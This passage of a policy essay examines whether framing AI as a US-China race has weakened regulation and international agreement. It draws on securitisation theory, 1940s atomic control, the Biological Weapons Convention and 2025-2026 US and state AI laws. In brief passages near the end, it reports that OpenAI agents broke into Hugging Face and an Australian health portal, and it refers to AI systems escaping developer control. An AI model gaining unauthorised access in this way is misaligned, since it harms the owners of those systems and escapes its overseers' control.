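The claim would look much stronger if Chinese leaders cited American speeches about winning when they adopted AGI as a goal, or if spending jumped after such a speech when there had been no new chip restrictions. Records of what Chinese officials told one another would be even better evidence, but historians may have to wait decades for those. The line about general AI in the 2026 five-year plan is weak evidence because it followed both years of American race talk and years of rapid AI progress that would have interested any government.

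Ó hÉigeartaigh and others who reject the race story argue both that China isn't racing to AGI and that talk of a race could encourage one. These claims are in some tension. If Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017 and China still wasn't racing to AGI in 2025, the talk can't be a very powerful cause. Perhaps Chinese leaders ignored it because they thought of AI as something like electricity, and so didn't find the threat of American dominance in it frightening. In that case the danger would come later, if they began to believe in superintelligence, because American threats to win would then sound like threats of conquest. But leaders who believed in superintelligence would have their own reasons to want it first, so it would be hard to say how much the threats had added.

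Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about the period before then, when some people in each country expect superintelligence and others expect only an important ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do. An American official may restrict chip exports to prevent world domination, while a Chinese official sees an attempt to keep China poor. The two countries could end up in a race without agreeing on its purpose.

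## What happened when earlier threats to humanity were treated as national contests?

When governments have argued about technologies that might destroy everyone, each has usually put its own country's security first. The political scientist Nathan Sears thought this habit explained why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. If he was right, race framing could stop governments from controlling AI at all. His explanation is hard to prove from history, though, because mutual fear tends to make governments both talk about national survival and refuse agreements.

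### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Suppose a coal power station near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If a missile from the same country killed five people, many would expect an attack on the launch site. Although the pollution kills more, people treat the missile as a security matter and the power station as one for diplomats and lawyers.

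Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, tries to explain how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how somebody with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the nation, and calls for measures that normal politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds if the people whose consent the speaker needs, such as voters, legislators or generals, accept the claim, whether or not it is true.

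Macrosecuritisation means treating a danger as a threat to the survival of humanity as a whole, which changes which measures look sensible. If the danger is that China will use AI against the United States, Americans have reason to build faster and keep secrets, whereas both countries have reason to hold back and let each other verify it if the danger is AI itself.

Governments can also avoid talk of survival altogether. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers must report to their regulators. They think this kind of risk management lasts longer than emergency measures and makes cooperation easier.

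### Sears's explanation

No world government can act on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide together whether anyone will. In his doctoral thesis, completed at the University of Toronto shortly before his death in March 2023, Nathan Sears argued that they may agree on extraordinary measures when they see the danger as one to humanity as a whole. But when each worries mainly about its own survival, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common threat. The online memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the thesis abstract.

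He thought three conditions determined which view prevailed: how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the people promoting each view had at home, and what political leaders believed about the threat. His main cases were the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He looked more briefly at seven others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and global warming.

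Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue called it an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states did too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. According to one summary of the thesis, four of the ten cases were at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

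Whether past efforts succeeded depends on the standard used. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, which looks like a success, but those countries still have thousands of warheads. Uchaev and Kvartalnov judge in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. If scholars can't agree on which cases were successes, it is hard to be confident about what caused success.

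In Sears's account, the national view prevails because the three conditions favour it, so changing the language may not be enough to change policy. Campaigners may be able to influence what leaders believe, and perhaps whom they listen to, but they can do little about the balance of power.

### The bomb in 1946

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal chaired its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In a report published in March, they argued that inspection alone could not police national atomic programmes, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

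The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions, because mining its own uranium would break the rules whatever the purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond before it could build many bombs.

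President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones quotes these words at the start of *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

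Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Each side asked the other to take the bigger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement in the Security Council and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

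The result fits Sears's thesis, but Baruch's speech complicates it, because he described the bomb as a danger to everyone while presenting a plan that preserved the American monopoly until the last stage. Hobson and Corry fear something close to this, that powerful states will present their own interests as humanity's. Sears could answer that the leaders never accepted the humanity framing, whatever their delegates said in New York. That is probably true, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the UN commission existed. But it suggests that a humanity framing achieves little unless leaders believe it enough to accept some risk to their own country.

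### Why the bomb stayed

Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the paper on the three dangers of an AI race, builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks how a technology that endangers humanity gets adopted and why it then becomes hard to remove. His online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

The first is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows then how dangerous it will become. In 1946 Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Their doubts about the danger to humanity were not absurd, since the United States had only a handful of bombs, enough to destroy cities but not civilisation. By the time the arsenals could threaten civilisation, governments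 had built alliances and military plans around them.

Rendall's second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but they would make the war that follows a failure of deterrence much worse. If deterrence had a 0.5% chance of failing each year (an invented figure), a president who serves four years would face a risk of about 2%, but the risk would be 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries. Each government may reasonably expect deterrence to hold while it is in office, even though the policy makes an eventual disaster almost certain.

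People alive today get most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence, while later generations and other countries bear much of the expected harm. Rendall's earlier paper, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. He doesn't think the public is knowingly putting itself first. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They seem to think of it as far off and beyond their control. Uchaev and Kvartalnov found a similar habit, a tendency to "eternalize" global threats, among policymakers in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

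This explanation weakens the case for blaming race framing. Rivalry helps explain why the superpowers built nuclear weapons, but short-sighted governments could keep a dangerous technology in use even if they stopped talking about winning. Politicians who stopped calling AI development a race might still leave the danger to their successors.

Rendall says only that the same pattern may apply to AI. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do. He doubts the common view that superintelligence is different, with a single period of danger that would end if we solved alignment. Making AI safe might be more like curing all disease than like curing polio, and a solution that worked for one system might fail for later ones.

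He borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. They earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cares mostly about the near future will be tempted to climb one more rung.

### The ban on biological weapons

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for a Soviet promise. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

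Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that states gave up their biological weapons programmes before negotiating the treaty, and did so mainly for national security rather than out of concern for humanity. The United States wanted to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and can infect the army that releases them. They are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so they appeal to countries that can't afford a nuclear arsenal. A country that already had one gained little from biological weapons and had a lot to lose if other countries acquired them.

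Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the American decision left the world with a lower risk of biological attack. The Soviet record makes this doubtful. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

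The convention was only a partial success. It ended the American programme for good and helped make biological weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union, one of its main parties, cheated for nearly twenty years. People who distrust China can cite this history, and so can people who want a treaty with it. The United States kept its independence despite the cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage can't be as relaxed about a rival's secret project.

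The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling the atomic bomb but later agreed to ban biological weapons, so rivalry alone doesn't decide the outcome. The weapons' military value seems to explain the difference better than the language used about them. In 1946 the bomb was the most important weapon in the world, whereas by 1969 the United States could easily do without biological weapons. The ozone layer was an easier case still, because no army depended on having more ozone-destroying chemicals than its enemy. Governments agreed to cut those chemicals in 1987.

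The United States and the Soviet Union made other arms control agreements out of self-interest while still treating each other as enemies. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they banned most nuclear tests. In 1968 they signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because neither wanted more countries to have them. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences.

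Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think national security can be a step toward protecting everyone. If the United States made AI companies guard their models to stop China from copying them, it would also make theft harder for terrorists. If it protected Americans by requiring safeguards against AI helping with biological weapons, people elsewhere would be safer too. They think the most important factors are which danger a government is guarding against and what it does about it. A government that fears AI-assisted biological attacks on its own citizens may do a great deal for humanity, while one that mainly fears coming second will probably take more risks.

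### Does the lesson carry over to AI?

In July 2024 a critic used Sears's thesis against Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in AI. Aschenbrenner's essays mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of their seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. The critic concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of story Sears had found most dangerous, and that the story could help bring about the race it described.

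Word counts are weak evidence, since a writer can care about humanity and still spend most of an essay on China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a broader set of 25 American texts, from government reports to scientists' statements. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.7% of the passages they coded concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In Biden's order, the shares were 1.6% and 20.3%. Scientists and technical organisations more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, though Aschenbrenner was an exception. These differences partly reflect what each writer was asked to do, and they don't show that the language changed any decision.

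The critique's best argument is against the plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. Politicians would have to win support for a crash programme by persuading people that the nation's survival depended on being ahead, and later persuade the same people that it was safe to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because the United States began it for fear of a German bomb and continued after learning that Germany was not close to having one. Scientists who wanted more caution also lost influence once the national-security establishment ran the project.

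The critic also saw some reasons for hope. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give up a weapon the other lacked, which was a large part of the trouble in 1946. Baruch's plan went from drafting to a vote within a year. Halting the most advanced AI would also directly affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels.

One of several objections from readers was that the critique's point was true by definition. If "macrosecuritisation failure" partly means an inadequate response, it is bound to be dangerous, and the open question is whether national framing causes it. The critic admitted that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, but maintained that Sears's cases supported the causal claim. The critic called this evidence, three detailed studies and a handful of shorter ones, limited but still significant.

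A second reader thought the critique treated framing as a free choice and neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had rejected a treaty because either side could break it and race to a decisive lead. If he is right, governments would compete however the threat was framed, and rivalry would cause both the national framing and the failure to agree. Sears's cases can't rule this out. We would need pairs of cases with similar rivalry and military stakes but different framing to separate the effect of framing from that of rivalry, and the bomb and biological weapons aren't such a pair.

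The critic admitted missing Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but replied that even if a treaty would be unstable, national securitisation would not be the best remaining choice, because governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics. This reply is sound but incomplete, since ordinary regulation in one country doesn't stop a foreign rival.

The reader who objected to the definition also doubted that a humanity framing was politically feasible, and wanted to approach national-security officials because they might have more influence over Republicans. The critic shared some of this pessimism about a second Trump administration but still thought Aschenbrenner's approach was one of the worst alternatives. The history of arms control partly supports the reader's view, because security officials have backed restraint when they could see how it benefited their own country.

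### Where AI is similar

AI shares some features with each earlier case. The table compares them on how easily outsiders can check what a country is doing, how much the technology is worth commercially, and how visible its harm has been.

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Biological weapons in 1972 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Large plants, but peaceful and military work overlap | Small laboratories, easy to disguise | Large data centres, but their use is hard to see |
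| Commercial value | Mostly hoped for | Almost none for the weapons themselves | Already very high |
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Little use in modern war | Limited incidents, no catastrophe |

AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons in how easily inspectors can check it. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of scarce chips, much as a bomb programme needs uranium and big industrial plants. But an inspector who finds a data centre can't easily tell whether it is running a shopping website or training a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues add that today's measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A finished model is also easy to copy and hide, like a germ and unlike a reactor.

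Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers proposed to deal with a similar overlap by forbidding countries to do the dangerous work themselves, for any purpose. Such a ban would be much harder with AI because of its commercial value. In 1946 hardly any company was making money from atomic power. In 1969 the American army gave up biological weapons it scarcely needed, while drug companies went on making vaccines. AI companies already sell their most capable systems to businesses and governments, so a ban on the next generation would threaten their investors and disappoint their customers. On Rendall's account of lock-in, AI may already be harder to control than the bomb was in 1946, even though the worst danger hasn't arrived.

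A visible disaster doesn't necessarily bring governments together. Baruch spoke less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and seeing what the bomb could do to a city didn't settle who should give it up first. Officials haven't seen an AI disaster and may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they do hear warnings from the heads of the companies building it, whereas the oil industry gave no such warnings about climate change. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success could also mislead governments. If developers control the first few very powerful systems without an accident, governments may assume that control will always work, as many now do about nuclear deterrence.

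## Has race framing weakened regulation at home?

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has cited American dominance in AI as a reason to cancel federal rules and to stop states from making their own. It has succeeded mostly where the president could act alone, and has often failed where he needed votes in Congress or the cooperation of governors.

### The reasons officials gave

Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which included reporting rules for the largest models. The new order required agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with Trump's policy, and to suspend or cancel them where the law allowed. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote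 human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and the order doesn't mention China.

In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as Nover reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). His main argument was that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). He also promised to keep the United States in the lead, and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. But his commercial argument against regulation didn't depend on a race, because a rule that kills an industry is bad whether or not a rival exists.

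The next attempt came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on competition with China, warning that the United States would lose the race without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

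Three weeks later the White House published "Winning the Race", an action plan that opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary for businesses, lists deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls as the means of winning it. The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Yet it called for research on controlling AI systems, government tests of the most capable models for national-security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Officials who want to win a race may still want to know whether their own country's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

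In December 2025 Trump tried to get part of what the Senate had refused him through an executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies the order on the grounds that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order threatened California most, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

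Two more attempts followed in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

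Trump's statements that autumn were less consistent than the orders. On 13 September he said he didn't want to give up the American lead over China and blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", but he accepted that some regulation was necessary, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he sounded more willing to accept safeguards, according to the headline of Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

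Ten days after that report, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* both have this wording. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules could still sign a strict American law. But in all three versions he also rejected anything that would control or stifle the technology, which leaves little room for such a law.

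### The laws that passed anyway

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act just over a week after the December order. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill that legislators had passed that June was meant to prevent disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. California's 2025 law on the most capable models has a similar threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and covers models that escape their developers' control. The stated reason for both laws was therefore to prevent catastrophes far smaller than extinction, so someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction could still support either of them.

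Illinois has since passed an AI audit law, and California passed more AI bills in 2026. Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that by June of that year states were increasingly regulating AI even though Trump had told them not to. Their legislators were looking at two present harms, how chatbots deal with children and how employers use AI, and at what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

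Colorado did weaken its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the act in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may well have contributed, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, before Trump returned to office. Levy reports that governors had already vetoed or derailed other broad bills, including some on bias, because they thought them too hard on the industry.

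The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was a voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, so a company that breaks its promise would not be breaking the law. The accord includes independent audits of whether AI systems operate as intended, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). This resembles a concern about misalignment, though such audits would also catch ordinary product faults. The accord is a small concession to worries about safety, and it is compatible with a policy of not slowing anyone down.

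Congress may go further in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Some Republicans also want to protect state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected even to a three-year federal ban on them because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

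### Would deregulation make the country safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, assesses the security argument on its own terms. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

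Abiri's best evidence that leads don't last is how fast the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. In January 2024 the top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%, even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. He also reports that the price of running a model of a given ability fell by more than 99% in two years.

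Newer evidence supports him less strongly. Epoch AI estimates that the American lead is about seven months, which is short, but a country can keep a lead that size for years if it advances as fast as its rival. If regulation slowed American laboratories by 10%, for example, while Chinese ones kept their pace, the Americans would lose 1.2 months a year and the lead would last nearly six years. If regulation slowed them by 2%, it would last about twenty-nine. The answer therefore depends mostly on the second assumption, about how much rules slow companies down.

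Abiri's evidence on this comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% faster than those using the usual process. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. These cases show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but they don't show that products reach the market faster with regulation than without it. He also cites a survey as early evidence about AI rules, but it was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. In it, 57% of institutional investors said clear regulation would do most to help that market grow.

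One of his few examples from AI supports the opposite conclusion. He is right that China isn't a lawless competitor, and he cites as evidence that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. He adds that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. But a six-month delay would use up most of a seven-month lead.

How much a rule slows a company depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents should cost very little compared with training a model, so Abiri is probably right about the laws in New York and California. Amodei has proposed a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, which would use up far more of the lead. People who put extinction first usually want rules like this, and Abiri's evidence doesn't help them much.

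Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually leads governments to deploy AI they can't control. Rivals needn't build a dangerous system if they can steal or download it. One of his examples is wrong. He writes that Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published that model for anyone to download. The first LLaMA leaked in 2023. His general point has still held up well, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any foreign enemy's involvement.

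The best reply to Abiri starts from his concession that giving up rules might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive benefits. Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that even a few months can matter. An opponent can add that rules on American companies don't stop Chinese ones from publishing dangerous models, and that legislatures don't reliably pass the well-designed laws Abiri has in mind. Abiri himself mentions the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law that he says raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

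This reply shows that speed can be valuable, but not that the United States should do without oversight. Anthropic got the benefit of Mythos by delaying its general release, and a law could require a company to do the same. The reply is a stronger argument against long delays than against disclosure, audits or tests before release.

### Europe relaxed its rules too

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act without claiming to be in a race for superintelligence. Rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on businesses. It had asked for advice on reducing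 that burden, especially for smaller firms, as early as April 2025.

Europe's delay suggests that ordinary worries about cost can weaken AI rules without any fear of a decisive strategic advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because European leaders also fear falling behind the United States and China, and Vance had rebuked them in his Paris speech, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The package also banned AI-generated intimate images. The EU kept its separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so the rules it weakened, like Colorado's, were those on present harms.

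### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give little sign that race framing has persuaded American voters that safety is optional, which is one way it might weaken regulation. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that wants more caution in AI development, asked Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Republicans and the same share of Democrats chose the careful approach. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a very powerful system, and 23% wanted it to build one quickly to outpace China.

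The first question's wording favoured the sponsor. It described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who cared only about national security could easily choose it.

A Gallup survey from spring 2025 is harder to dismiss, because its sponsor was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against its rivals. Of those surveyed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup didn't mention China in the question. But 79% of the same people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most Americans seem to want both a lead in AI and rules for it.

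More recent surveys have found similar worries but have not tested the trade-off against China. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought keeping human control over it was an important government priority, according to IBTimes UK. To measure the effect of race framing, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one.

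### Cause or justification?

The Senate vote is the best evidence that race framing has limited power. Cruz and others made the China argument very plainly, but 99 senators still voted to remove the ban, making this a failed attempt at securitisation in the theory's terms.

Politicians have also combined race framing with regulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, but also called for safeguards. The House's new bipartisan AI safety caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. If race framing accompanies both more and less regulation, it can't by itself explain why a government chose less.

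Advocates of overriding state laws have changed their arguments but not their aim. At the December 2026 panel that Keith reported on, the CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, spoke about companies facing conflicting state rules. His group's economist claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. This estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Companies that operate in fifty states would want one set of rules even if China had no AI industry, and technology companies did much to spread the race story.

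Race framing could still have caused the executive orders, because a president can sign one without persuading anyone else. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in December 2026 that Trump believes China would use AI as a weapon and dominate the world if it got ahead. If O'Reilly is right, that belief may have mattered a great deal, although Trump's willingness to sell China advanced chips is hard to reconcile with it. But Trump has also opposed regulation in many industries where nobody talks about a race, so he would probably have revoked Biden's order anyway.

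Fear of China also does not easily explain the differences between states, since China poses the same threat to all of them. Colorado weakened its AI law and New York passed one within six months of each other. Local industry, the governor's views and the kind of harm each law addressed seem to have mattered more.

The framing may have had more influence on what the laws contain. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Hochul then negotiated a version without the ban, closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure. Companies had lobbied for changes, and there is no good evidence that fear of China decided the matter. But race framing makes it hardest to defend rules that can keep a finished model off the market, because legislators who vote for them have to explain what happens if a Chinese company releases a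 similar model first.

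## Does race framing rule out agreement with China?

Race framing hasn't stopped the United States and China from making agreements about AI. In 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about accidents. By the American account, their presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Many people who put extinction risk first want limits on how powerful AI systems may become or how fast companies may build them, but neither government has accepted such limits.

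### From Geneva to Mythos

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to talk about AI escaping human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed this worry as academic and turned to American export controls, which the Chinese saw as an attempt to hold their country back.

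Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since equal limits would have kept the United States ahead. Some Americans, in turn, suspect that China exaggerates how far behind it is in order to win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims.

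In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, and the agreement included no inspections. Either country could keep the agreement and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a launch.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says it wasn't particularly interested. That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed how good its new Mythos model was at hacking. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarmed officials in both countries discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would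 take everything.

### The incident channel

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health portal. An AI system could evidently cause an international incident that no government ordered.

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including drones and chatbots, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about systems far more capable than humans.

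In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

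Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington couldn't warn Beijing about accidents that American companies hadn't disclosed to it. California and New York have passed laws requiring such reports, but the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

A warning also has to be believable. A government that had attacked a foreign power grid on purpose could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident, so the other side would want evidence. Providing that evidence might require revealing how a secret model works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two countries protect sensitive information.

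The hotline set up in 1963 let American and Soviet leaders talk in a crisis, but it didn't reduce their nuclear arsenals. A similar channel for AI between the US and China could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the next model any safer. It might also give other countries time to protect their networks from an escaped AI system, if the developer noticed the escape quickly enough.

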